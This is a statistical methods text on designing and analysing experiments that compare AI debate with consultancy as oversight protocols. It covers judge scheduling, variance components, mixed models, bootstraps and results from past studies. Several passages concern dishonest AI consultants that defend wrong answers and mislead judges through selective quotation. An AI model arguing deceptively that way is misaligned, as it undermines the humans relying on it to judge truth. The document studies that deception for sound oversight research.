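Experimenters cannot randomise sides in open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, or in the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, where one debater chooses its side. Stronger models will choose the correct answer more often, especially on easy questions, so a judge who simply trusts them will look accurate. Both protocols should therefore start from the same chosen answers. Elasky and colleagues also gave correct and incorrect answers equal weight when scoring judges, and compared protocols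 only on questions with valid results in every protocol. Otherwise, a protocol that often failed to produce valid results on hard questions would have been left with an easier set.

Finally, experimenters should run debate and consultancy over the same period, which Michael and colleagues could not do because they added consultancy partway through. Judges improve with practice, participants leave, and companies update their AI models. If all the debates come first, any of these changes will look like an effect of the protocol. Mixing the protocols within each judge's schedule spreads the changes evenly across both. Khan and colleagues also reduced learning by giving judges no feedback after their initial training.

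### New transcripts and new verdicts

Suppose the same two debaters argue a question twice, and an AI judge gives two verdicts on each transcript. If both verdicts on the first transcript are right and both on the second are wrong, the transcripts probably differ in quality. If each transcript receives one right and one wrong verdict, the judge is probably inconsistent. One question is weak evidence, but repeating the comparison over many questions separates T from E.

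The smallest useful arrangement is two transcripts with two verdicts on each, and it is enough to use it on a random subset of the questions. A single transcript gives no information about T, even with ten verdicts, and T cannot be separated from E if each transcript has only one verdict.

Repeated verdicts from an AI judge have to be newly generated, not stored answers. Khan and colleagues ran their AI judges at temperature 0, and Carro and colleagues did the same with their commercial models. At this setting a model nearly always gives its most probable response, so repeated verdicts will nearly always agree and the estimate of E will be close to zero. That estimate is accurate for a judge that will always run at temperature 0, but not for the same model at a higher temperature. A verdict on a swapped transcript also includes any effect of position, so it is not a pure replicate.

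With human judges, the closest substitute for a repeated verdict is a verdict from a second judge, but the difference between the two verdicts then also reflects differences between the judges.

### CyclicJudge and the cost of verdicts

When each verdict costs money, experimenters must choose between giving one transcript to several judges and giving each judge a new transcript. *CyclicJudge* studies this choice for benchmarks scored by AI judges. In the formula below, K is the number of judges on the panel, n is the number of scenarios in the benchmark, and B is the number of judge calls the budget allows per scenario. β is the variance between a model's responses to the same scenario, γ is the variance between the judges' average scores, and ε is the remaining variance, including interactions. Excluding variance from the choice of scenarios, the variance of the model's overall score is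 as follows.

| Strategy | With five judges and five calls per scenario | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | One response, scored by all five judges | (Kβ + ε) / (nB) | 0.0070 |
| Random judge | Five responses, each scored by a judge drawn at random | (β + γ + ε) / (nB) | 0.0067 |
| CyclicJudge | Five responses, each scored by a different judge | (β + ε) / (nB) | 0.0044 |

The first strategy removes γ because it weights every judge equally, but its five calls cover only one response, so β counts five times. The second strategy covers five responses, but a lenient judge may by chance score more of them than a strict one. CyclicJudge covers five responses and gives every judge an equal share.

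The example uses the paper's estimates for Qwen 2.5 7B (β = 0.266, γ = 0.947 and ε = 1.486) on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks scored from 1 to 10. Cycling reduces the variance by 35% compared with random assignment. Across the five models tested, the reduction was about 27–40%.

These percentages leave out the variance from the choice of scenarios, so they apply only to scores on these 80 tasks. Generalizing to similar tasks requires adding the variance between scenarios divided by the number of scenarios, which for Qwen is 1.530 / 80, or 0.019. That is several times larger than any figure in the table, and including it reduces the improvement from 35% to 9%.

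The paper also took repeated subsamples of the data, ranked the five models in each, and checked whether the top model matched the full panel's choice. With five calls per scenario, a single judge picked a different top model 51% of the time, compared with 33% for random assignment, 27% for all judges and 20% for CyclicJudge. With 50 calls, the single judge still differed from the panel about half the time, while CyclicJudge did so only 0.2% of the time. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support, a single judge disagreed with the panel 20% of the time and the other three strategies never did. Using several judges therefore mattered more than how the calls were divided among them. Agreement with the panel doesn't show that the panel is right, because the panel's average keeps any bias that all five judges share.

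The method carries over to debate with transcripts in place of responses and questions in place of scenarios. Each protocol needs its own cycle through the judges, so that every judge has the same weight in debate as in consultancy. The judge effect J then cancels from the comparison, and the PJ effects contribute only their mean for this panel. If a single cycle ran through a list that alternated between protocols, then with four judges, the first and third would see only debates and the second and fourth only consultancies. The paper also recommends shuffling the scenarios first, since a list sorted by theme could give one judge all the questions of one kind.

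Cycling cancels only each judge's *average* offset. Ben's advantage on questions about ships does not cancel, because other judges handle the other questions. It adds noise that shrinks only as the number of verdicts grows. Cycling also does not help the results generalise to new judges, which still requires a larger panel.

The budget also counts only judge calls and leaves out the cost of generating responses. A debate of several rounds may cost far more than a verdict. If a transcript costs ten times as much as a verdict, five transcripts with one verdict each cost as much as 55 verdicts. With the variances from the Qwen example, spending the same amount on transcripts that all five judges read would cut the variance by more than half, because each transcript would yield five verdicts.

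Cycling with one verdict per transcript also cannot separate T from E. *CyclicJudge* estimated its components from data in which all five judges had scored every response. A debate experiment could do the same with a small, fully crossed set of questions and use cycling for the rest.

### A schedule for six judges and twelve questions

Suppose six people judge fixed transcripts of debates and consultancies on 12 questions, each about a different story. One AI model plays every debater and consultant. The experimenters number the questions at random and randomly split the judges into two groups of three. Ada, Ben and Cara judge questions 1–6 in debate and 7–12 in consultancy. Dev, Eve and Finn do the reverse.

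Each question has two independently generated debates, D1 and D2, and two consultancies, one with an honest consultant (C+) and one with a dishonest consultant (C−).

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | D1 | D1 | D2 | D1 | D2 | D2 | C+ | C+ | C− | C+ | C− | C− |
| Ben | D1 | D2 | D1 | D2 | D1 | D2 | C+ | C− | C+ | C− | C+ | C− |
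| Cara | D2 | D1 | D1 | D2 | D2 | D1 | C− | C+ | C+ | C− | C− | C+ |
| Dev | C+ | C+ | C− | C+ | C− | C− | D1 | D1 | D2 | D1 | D2 | D2 |
| Eve | C+ | C− | C+ | C− | C+ | C− | D1 | D2 | D1 | D2 | D1 | D2 |
| Finn | C− | C+ | C+ | C− | C− | C+ | D2 | D1 | D1 | D2 | D2 | D1 |

The schedule produces 72 verdicts, 36 in each protocol, from 48 transcripts. Each judge sees six debates and six consultancies, three with an honest consultant and three with a dishonest one, and never sees the same question twice. Each question receives three verdicts in each protocol, two from judges who read the same transcript and one from a judge who read the other. The debates therefore give some information about T, but the consultancies do not, because their two transcripts also differ in which answer the consultant defends.

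For each judge, the correct answer should appear first in three of the six debates and three of the six consultancies, chosen at random. Each judge's 12 trials should come in random order within blocks of four, each with two debates and two consultancies, so that practice and fatigue affect both protocols equally.

To see how the schedule handles questions of unequal difficulty, suppose judges average 80% in debate and 70% in consultancy, but questions 1–6 are 10 points harder than questions 7–12. The first group scores 75% in both debate and consultancy, a difference of zero. The second scores 85% in debate and 65% in consultancy, a difference of 20 points. The average of the two differences is 10 points, which matches the true difference. If all six judges had followed the first group's schedule, debate would have appeared to make no difference.

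The analysis must account for the split. Without chance variation in individual verdicts, the six judges' differences would be 0, 0, 0, 20, 20 and 20. Treating these as a simple sample gives a standard error of 4.5 points, even though every judge gains exactly 10 points from debate. *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research* (1995) warns that ignoring the counterbalancing in this way reduces an experiment's power. A model with a term for each question removes the artificial spread.

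The same grid works for live judging, but every cell then needs its own debate or consultancy. This raises the number of transcripts from 48 to 72 and leaves each with a single verdict. To compare two debater models, the experimenters could have one model produce every D1 and the other every D2, but they would then lose the information about T, because the two debates on each question would come from different models.

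## Estimating the variance components

After collecting the verdicts, the analyst has to estimate how much of their variation came from judges, questions and other sources. For a small, complete table, this takes a few minutes by hand. Larger and messier experiments need software, but its output is easier to interpret once the analyst has done one calculation on paper.

### Four questions and three judges

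Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara all read the same four debates, each on a different question. The table shows the probability each judge gave to the correct answer.

| Question | Ada | Ben | Cara | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The question means range from 0.4 to 0.8, but part of that spread is due to chance. Even equally difficult questions would have slightly different means, because each mean is based on only three scores. We therefore estimate the leftover variation first and subtract its contribution.

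If question and judge effects were additive, each score would equal the question's mean plus the judge's mean minus the overall mean. For Ada on question 1, that is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9, the probability she gave. On question 3, the additive prediction for Ada is 0.8, but she gave 0.9, which leaves a residual of +0.1. Ben's residual on question 3 is −0.1. On question 4, Ada's residual is −0.1 and Ben's is +0.1. The other eight residuals are zero.

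The next step is to calculate three mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary freely.

- **Residual.** The squared residuals add up to 0.04. Residuals must sum to zero in every row and column, so only (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 of the 12 can vary freely. The mean square is 0.04 / 6 = 0.0067.
- **Questions.** The question means differ from 0.6 by 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. The squares add up to 0.10, which we multiply by 3 because each mean represents three scores. With 3 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 0.30 / 3 = 0.10.
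- **Judges.** The judge means differ from 0.6 by 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The squares add up to 0.02, which we multiply by 4 because each mean represents four scores. With 2 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 0.08 / 2 = 0.04.

On average, the question mean square equals the residual variance plus three times the question component, and the judge mean square equals the residual variance plus four times the judge component. Solving for the components gives the following estimates.

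| Component | Calculation | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | (0.10 − 0.0067) / 3 | 0.031 | 18 points |
| Judge | (0.04 − 0.0067) / 4 | 0.008 | 9 points |
| Residual | 0.0067 | 0.007 | 8 points |

Questions therefore account for about two-thirds of the total variance. The question component also includes chance variation in how each debate went, because all three judges read the same transcript. The judge component combines a judge's general skill with any special aptitude for judging debates, because the table contains no consultancies.

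The residual mixes the interaction between question and judge with noise. Ada's unexpectedly high probability on question 3 could come from her knowledge of the subject or from chance, and only a second verdict from her on the same transcript could help distinguish the two. If repeated verdicts showed a noise variance of 0.004, the remaining 0.003 of the residual variance would be interaction.

Stored responses can spoil this check. Anand collected three verdicts for every combination of system, question and AI judge, but 99.8% of the repeats were initially stored copies of the first response. The noise variance therefore appeared to be zero, and the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the copies only because the logs included an identifier for each response.

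The same method can estimate how much the benefit of debate varies. If AI judges have judged every question under both protocols, the analyst can fill the table with the differences between them (debate minus consultancy). The judge component of that table is the variance of the judges' gains. It is four times the PJ component of the full model when the protocols are coded +1 and −1, because each gain is then twice the judge's protocol effect.

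### Missing verdicts and restricted maximum likelihood

Mean squares work well only when the table is complete. Cara is the strictest of the three judges, so if she had skipped question 4, its mean would have risen from 0.40 to 0.45, even though the question would have been no easier.

Uneven numbers of observations also distort the overall average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A simple average of all the answers is about 78%, which is closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. A model that treats coding and reasoning as two draws from a wider set of abilities puts overall performance midway between the two scores. In a debate experiment, a judge who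 gives five times as many verdicts as anyone else distorts the simple average in the same way.

The usual solution is to fit a mixed model, which estimates all the effects together. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, but it tends to underestimate variance components. It measures spread around the estimated average, which generally lies closer to the data than the true average does. If our three judges' means contained no noise, maximum likelihood would divide their squared deviations by 3, giving a variance of 0.0067. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for estimating the average from the same data by dividing by 2, giving 0.01. With five judges, the maximum likelihood estimate would be a fifth smaller than the REML estimate.

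For complete, balanced data, REML gives the same estimates as mean squares if none of them is negative. It would give 0.031, 0.008 and 0.007 for our table. Unlike mean squares, it works when judges saw different numbers of questions.

### Writing the model for software

Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4*, describe a widely used free package for the programming language R. Its `lmer` function needs a table with one row per verdict and a formula. For a debate experiment with several debaters, the formula could be:

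```
score ~ protocol
        + (protocol | judge)
        + (protocol | question)
        + (protocol | debater)
        + (1 | transcript)
```

The first `protocol` is a fixed effect, the average difference between protocols. The terms in brackets are random effects. `(protocol | judge)` gives each judge their own average and protocol effect, and is used to estimate the J component, the PJ component and the correlation between them. The next two lines do the same for questions and debaters. `(1 | transcript)` adds chance variation between transcripts, provided that some transcripts have several verdicts. Adding `(1 | judge:question)` includes the interaction between judges and questions, but requires at least two verdicts from the same judge on the same question.

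Three details can change the results without producing an error message.

Each transcript needs a unique label. If every question has transcripts called D1 and D2, the formula above will treat all the D1s as one transcript.

The protocol column should contain the numbers +1 and −1 to match the coding of the full model. R codes a column of words as 0 and 1 by default, which changes the meaning of the judge component.

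Using a double bar instead of a single one, as in `(protocol || judge)`, removes the correlation. This makes the model easier to fit, but Bates and colleagues warn that the results then depend on the predictor's zero point. If the protocols are coded +1 and −1, the model assumes that how much debate helps a judge is unrelated to the judge's overall accuracy, whereas coding consultancy as 0 and debate as 1 makes it unrelated to the judge's accuracy in consultancy.

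When different models debate each other, a single debater column cannot show which model argued for the correct answer. For the debates, the analyst can instead use the terms `(1 | honest) + (1 | dishonest) + (1 | honest:dishonest)`, which correspond to H, F and M in the formula for debaters' skill. `lmer` then treats a model's honest and dishonest skills as uncorrelated, although they probably aren't. Estimating the correlation requires more flexible software.

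Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, show the output for a very large psychology experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words. A similar or dissimilar string flashed briefly before each one. People responded 16 milliseconds faster on average after a similar string, a difference called a priming effect.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
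|---|---|---|
| Participants' speed | 100 ms | 29.4% |
| Words' difficulty | 44 ms | 5.6% |
| Priming effect across participants | 5.3 ms | 0.08% |
| Priming effect across words | 4.5 ms | 0.06% |
| Residual | 149 ms | 64.9% |

Differences in participants' speed matter little for the comparison, because each person responded under both conditions. How much priming varies across participants matters more. The standard deviation is only 5.3 milliseconds, a third of the average effect, so nearly everyone probably responds faster after a similar string. Estimating such a small component took 376,476 responses, and Brysbaert and Stevens caution that estimates this small are unstable when the residual is so large. The equivalent in a debate experiment is the PJ component, which shows whether nearly every judge benefits from debate.

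### Right-or-wrong verdicts

The 4-by-3 table used probabilities, but many experiments record only whether each verdict was correct. Mean squares still work on a complete table of ones and zeros, and they give components on the accuracy scale, which is enough to calculate the standard error of an average accuracy. However, the noise variance of a right-or-wrong verdict is 0.25 when its probability of being correct is 50% and 0.09 when it is 90%, so components estimated from one set of questions may not apply to an easier or harder set.

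A logistic mixed model deals with this by treating each verdict as a binary outcome with its own probability. It uses the log-odds version of the full model, with normally distributed random effects. In lme4, the analyst replaces `lmer` with `glmer` and adds `family = binomial`. The package has no REML for these models, so variance components estimated from a few judges tend to be too small.

Educational researchers developed similar models for exams. Eckes describes a logistic mixed model that Choi and Wilson used to combine generalizability theory with item response theory, which relates the chance of a correct answer to a person's ability and a question's difficulty. NIST uses a similar model for AI benchmarks. When its assumptions hold, the model gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do. It also estimates each question's difficulty, which can reveal faulty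 questions. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. In a debate experiment, a question that nearly every judge gets wrong should be checked in case the answer key is wrong.

The components are variances on the log-odds scale. If the judge effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, a judge one standard deviation above average has e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the average judge's odds of being right on any given question. The difference in percentage points depends on how hard the question is.

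Some software reports a judge's share of the variance on this scale by assuming a hidden continuous score behind each verdict, with noise of variance π²/3, or about 3.29. With a judge component of 0.25 and a question component of 2.25, judges account for 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25 + 3.29), or 4%, of the variance in that score, not of the variance in whether verdicts are correct.

### Converting log-odds to accuracy

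Multiplying a standard deviation in log-odds by p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, roughly converts it to a standard deviation in accuracy. At an accuracy of 75%, a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 9 percentage points.

Simulation is more reliable when questions vary a lot. Suppose μ is 1.5 for a single protocol, question effects have a standard deviation of 1.5, judge effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are no interactions. The analyst draws one random judge effect and adds it and μ to each of thousands of random question effects. The analyst then converts each sum to a probability and averages the probabilities to get that judge's accuracy. Repeating this for thousands of judges gives the variance of their accuracies.

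In this example, an average judge is right 82% of the time on an average question but only 75% of the time over all questions, because hard questions lower accuracy more than easy ones raise it. A judge one standard deviation below average is right 67% of the time, and one above is right 81% of the time. The standard deviation of judges' accuracy is therefore about 7 percentage points, and the judge variance component on the accuracy scale is about 0.005. The rough conversion gives more than 9 points, which is too high because skill makes little difference on very easy and very hard questions.

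The same effect makes judges look more alike as accuracy approaches 100%. The table shows how much judges' accuracy varies at different accuracy levels when the standard deviation in log-odds stays at 0.5, assuming equally difficult questions.

| Average judge | One SD below | One SD above | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 62% | 12.2 points |
| 75% | 65% | 83% | 9.3 points |
| 90% | 85% | 94% | 4.6 points |
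| 95% | 92% | 97% | 2.4 points |

This can mislead a comparison of protocols. Suppose average judges score 90% in debate and 70% in consultancy, and the log-odds standard deviation is 0.5 in both. On the accuracy scale, the judge component will be about five times as large in consultancy. That difference comes entirely from the higher average in debate, so it doesn't show that debate makes judges more consistent. The accuracy scale is still the right one for a team that wants to know how much accuracy depends on its choice of judge, because a poor judge lowers accuracy less in debate. Claims about differences in judging skill need the log-odds scale.

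### Repeated verdicts that nearly always agree

An AI judge that gives ten verdicts on the same transcript may be right all ten times or wrong all ten. A logistic model with only judge and question effects can't easily produce this pattern, because it treats the ten verdicts as independent given the judge and the question.

Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern when AI agents repeatedly attempted tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 100%. A beta-binomial model, which gives each combination its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution, fitted the results better. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, likewise found that a beta-binomial model was a markedly better fit for results on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon.

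The beta distribution's concentration parameter, φ, controls how much the success rates vary. Any two verdicts on the same combination have a correlation of 1 / (φ + 1). When φ is 1, the correlation is 0.5, and ten repeated verdicts provide as much information about average accuracy as 1.8 independent ones. If the experiment has repeats, adding `(1 | judge:question)` or a transcript term can account for much of this correlation and show where it comes from.

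### Zero estimates and singular fits

Estimating a variance component from mean squares can give a negative number, which is impossible for a true variance. If the judge mean square in our table had been 0.004, the estimated judge component would have been (0.004 − 0.0067) / 4, or about −0.0007. That would mean the judges' averages were closer together than noise alone would usually make them.

With so little data, the estimated judge component can easily be negative. If the effects are normally distributed, an experiment with four questions and three identical judges gives a negative estimate 58% of the time. Even when the true component is 0.008, as large as our estimate, this happens 15% of the time.

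Analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero. *CyclicJudge* does this for the variance between repeated responses from Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, and explains that the zeros mean the variance was negligible compared with the noise, not absent.

REML keeps variance estimates at or above zero. lme4 warns of a *singular fit* when an estimated variance is zero or the estimated correlation between two effects is exactly +1 or −1. Both are common in debate experiments, because `(protocol | judge)` requires estimating two variances and a correlation, perhaps from only five judges.

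Removing the correlation often solves the problem. Removing the PJ component requires more care, even if its estimate is zero, because the model then assumes that debate helps every judge equally. The margin of error for the average benefit may then be too small for a claim about judges outside the experiment.

### The interval for five judges

Suppose an experiment has enough questions to measure each judge's accuracy almost exactly, and accuracies are normally distributed across the judge population. If the accuracies of k judges have a sample variance of s², the 95% confidence interval for the population variance runs from (k − 1)s² / b to (k − 1)s² / a, where a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

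For five judges, a is 0.484 and b is 11.14, so the interval runs from 0.36 to 8.26 times the estimate. If the estimated judge component is 0.01, the interval is 0.0036 to 0.083. The table gives the interval for the standard deviation when the estimate is 10 percentage points.

| Judges | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 to 62.8 points |
| 5 | 6.0 to 28.7 points |
| 10 | 6.9 to 18.3 points |
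| 20 | 7.6 to 14.6 points |
| 50 | 8.4 to 12.5 points |

The upper limit for three judges is impossible, since accuracies between 0 and 100% cannot have a standard deviation above 50 points. The normal distribution is a poor approximation when the interval is this wide.

Noise in each judge's accuracy widens the interval further. In the earlier example of five judges who each gave 100 verdicts on different questions, noise would add about 0.0016 to the variance of their averages. If the estimated judge component were 0.01, the interval for the standard deviation would widen to roughly 5 to 31 points. More questions would narrow it towards 6 to 29 points, but narrowing it further would require more judges.

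Even with dozens of levels, a variance estimate can be quite uncertain. Anand's main comparisons covered 42 AI systems, and the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself. An estimate of the judge variance from a handful of judges should therefore be published with an interval. Two experiments with five judges each could report judge standard deviations of 8 and 20 points even if the true value were the same in both.

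### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The resulting posterior distribution gives a range of plausible values for every variance component, so the analyst is not left with a single estimate of exactly zero.

HiBayES uses models of this kind with *partial pooling*, which pulls each estimate towards the group average, especially when there is little data. Suppose judges' accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A judge who gets 9 out of 10 verdicts right would have an estimated accuracy of about 80%, and one who gets 90 out of 100 right would have about 88%.

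HiBayES uses half-normal priors for standard deviations, which are the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. The scale of the prior matters a great deal when there are only five judges. Several of the examples by Luettgau and colleagues use a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation is below 0.2, or less than 4 percentage points at 75% accuracy. This prior gives a standard deviation of 10 points or more (about 0.53 in log-odds) a probability of only about one in ten million. Using it in a debate experiment could make very different judges look nearly identical. A scale of 0.5, which Luettgau and colleagues use for differences between tasks, raises the 95% limit to about 18 points. Analysts should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and, if the judge component changes substantially, report that the data cannot determine it.

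The software draws thousands of samples from the posterior, usually in several independent chains. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking that the chains agree (a statistic called R-hat should be close to 1) and that there are few or no divergences, which are warnings that the sampler has failed to explore part of the distribution properly. The samples also make it simpler to convert results to the accuracy scale, because the analyst can convert each sample and read off an interval. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly calculates reliability coefficients from each sample instead of from a single set of estimates.

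The HiBayES paper recommends treating two AI systems as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This is unsafe because, with little data, a wide interval can easily contain a narrow one even when the systems differ considerably. Showing that two protocols are equally good requires a narrow interval for the difference between them.

### Resampling judges and questions

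The bootstrap needs no prior. It creates thousands of new datasets by drawing from the original with replacement, recalculates the result for each, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Drawing individual verdicts would treat them as independent. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a method that avoids this by drawing judges and questions separately and keeping the verdicts whose judge and question were both drawn. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the rule for duplicates. If a resample includes Ada twice and question 3 three times, each of her verdicts on that question appears six times. If she never judged it, the resample has no verdict for that pair.

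No bootstrap is exact for crossed factors. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, show that resampling individual observations can severely underestimate the variance of an average, while resampling each factor separately slightly overestimates it in large datasets. In their extreme example, 100 million Netflix film ratings, resampling individual ratings would understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

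With few judges, resampling can make some parts of the variance too small and others too large. Suppose five judges each judge the same 100 questions, and the variance components are 0.01 for judges, 0.04 for questions and 0.122 for everything else. The true standard error of the average accuracy is 5.1 percentage points. Resampling individual verdicts gives an estimate of only 1.9 points. Resampling judges and questions separately gives 5.1 points, but only because two errors happen to cancel: the judges' contribution to the variance is a fifth too small, and the remaining noise is about 2.6 times too large. With other variance components, these errors would not generally cancel.

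This method is less suitable for estimating the judge component. Five judges can form only 126 different resamples, and a typical one contains three or four distinct judges plus duplicates, which look like judges with identical skill. The parametric bootstrap, which Anand used, avoids duplicates by simulating new judges and questions from the fitted model. But it treats the estimated components as the true values. If the judge component was estimated as zero, every simulated judge will be identical, and the interval will be far too narrow.

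*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares bootstraps with Bayesian hierarchical models on AI benchmarks. As the amount of data changed, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped an AI agent were four times as stable as those from a cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful in small experiments, but it doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate, because priors and partial pooling make estimates stable even when they are wrong.

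### Treating judges as fixed

The remaining option is to stop estimating the judge component. With judges as a fixed factor, the formula becomes

```
correct ~ protocol * judge + (protocol | question)
```

which gives a separate protocol effect for each judge. It works even with two judges, but supports no claim about others.

The analyst can still describe how much those judges differ. *CyclicJudge* calculates the average squared difference between each judge and the panel's mean, then subtracts the part due to noise. For Ada, Ben and Cara, this gives 0.0056, compared with 0.0083 when they are treated as a sample from a larger population. The smaller figure is correct for a claim about these three because they are the whole panel.

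If an experiment has only five AI judges but readers will want to apply the result to other AI judges, the experimenters can supplement the fixed-judge analysis with a Bayesian model that treats judges as random, and show its results under two priors. With 20 or more human judges, random effects are a better starting point, and REML and a Bayesian model will usually give similar answers.

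## How much debaters, judges and questions mattered in past experiments

Planning a debate experiment requires a rough estimate of the size of each variance component. Past experiments offer some guidance, although most were designed to compare protocols and reported the variation between judges or questions only in an appendix. Their AI results from before 2025 are a poor guide to how current models argue or judge, because the debaters were models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, which are several generations old. The findings about human judges should be less outdated.

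### 413 sessions with 19 people

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants, who worked as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. All the judges were human, but GPT-4 supplied the arguments in some sessions.

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds |
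|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by 10 points (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference.

Consultancy began only in June and the GPT-4 sessions in July, so each condition had a different mix of judges. To check whether the different mix explained the result, Michael and colleagues fitted a logistic mixed model. It represents the log-odds of a correct verdict as the sum of four terms: a baseline of 1.8, an effect of the condition, the judge's general skill, and the judge's skill specific to that condition.

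The next table converts their estimates to accuracy. In AI consultancy, for example, the two judge variances add up to 3.0, which gives a standard deviation of 1.73. Judges one standard deviation below and above the average have log-odds of 0.07 and 3.53, or accuracies of 52% and 97%.

| Condition | Condition effect | Judge variance (general + particular) | Average judge | One SD below | One SD above |
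|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0 | 0.2 + 0 | 86% | 79% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | −0.7 | 0.2 + 0.3 | 75% | 60% | 86% |
| AI debate | −0.5 | 0.2 + 0.6 | 79% | 60% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 0.0 | 0.2 + 2.8 | 86% | 52% | 97% |

The data are too thin to show that it matters enormously who questions a GPT-4 consultant, although the estimates suggest this at face value. They also suggest that it hardly matters who judges a human debate. If all 19 people took part, the 76 AI consultancies averaged about four per judge. If every judge had the same 80% chance of being right, 41% of them would get all four verdicts right and 18% would get no more than two. The model allows for such luck, but it cannot estimate a variance precisely from so few verdicts, and Michael and colleagues gave no interval for the 2.8.

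The model's setup also prevents any other condition from having a lower estimated judge variance than human debate, whatever the data looked like. Human debate is the reference condition, so its condition-specific variance is fixed at zero, and every other condition can only add to the shared 0.2.

Individual records are just as hard to interpret. The two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them. But a judge with the average accuracy of 84% would get 18 debates in a row right about 4% of the time, so one or two perfect records among 19 judges could be luck.

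The model was mainly meant to test the protocol effect, which remained barely significant (p = 0.0487). That p-value implies a 95% interval for the effect of human consultancy from about −1.4 to just below 0. The average judge's accuracy in consultancy could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 86%, compared with 86% in debate. The model has no term for questions or debaters. If either matters, the true interval is probably wider and could include zero.

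### Judges differed most when a consultant was lying

Khan and colleagues had more data on each judge. In their main experiment with human judges, begun in December 2023, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, or about 45 verdicts each. The judges' accuracy varied more in consultancy than in debate, and almost all of the extra variation came from consultants who were defending the wrong answer.

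Their analysis of the mistakes suggests why. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Judges differ in how well they see through selective quotation. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce the missing quotation, so the verdict depends less on the judge's own suspicion.

Part of the difference is probably noise, however. Each judge saw about 23 debates and 23 consultancies. Because a random draw decided which consultants were honest, Khan and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy with honest consultants and with dishonest ones, each based on only about 11 verdicts. Given overall accuracies of 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy, chance alone would give equally skilled judges' scores a standard deviation of about 7 points in debate and 8 or 9 in consultancy. Khan and colleagues compared the spreads without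 subtracting this noise. They had also dropped the quarter of their recruits who agreed least with the others, so unselected judges would probably vary more under both protocols.

AI judges showed the opposite pattern. More capable models were clearly better at judging debates but hardly better at judging consultancies, where accuracy was close to chance.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Advantage of debate |
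|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| AI | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The choice between human and AI judges thus changed the advantage of debate by 12 points, which is more than the full advantage debate gave human judges. An estimate of the protocol-judge interaction from one judge population is a poor guide to the interaction in another. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* also found that judges' performance in debates rose with their general capability.

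An AI judge's instructions can matter as much as the underlying model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o judged debates about COVID-19 with 69.8% accuracy. When its prompt described a particular person's background and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also received the description. Each level of the judge factor should therefore specify the prompt as well as the model.

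### Do a judge's prior beliefs matter?

The same study is the most direct test of whether an identifiable trait explains the differences between human judges. Its judges were 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They judged claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread" in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which GPT-4o supplied the arguments.

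| Judges' beliefs | Debate | Consultancy | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 71.1% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 69.0% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |

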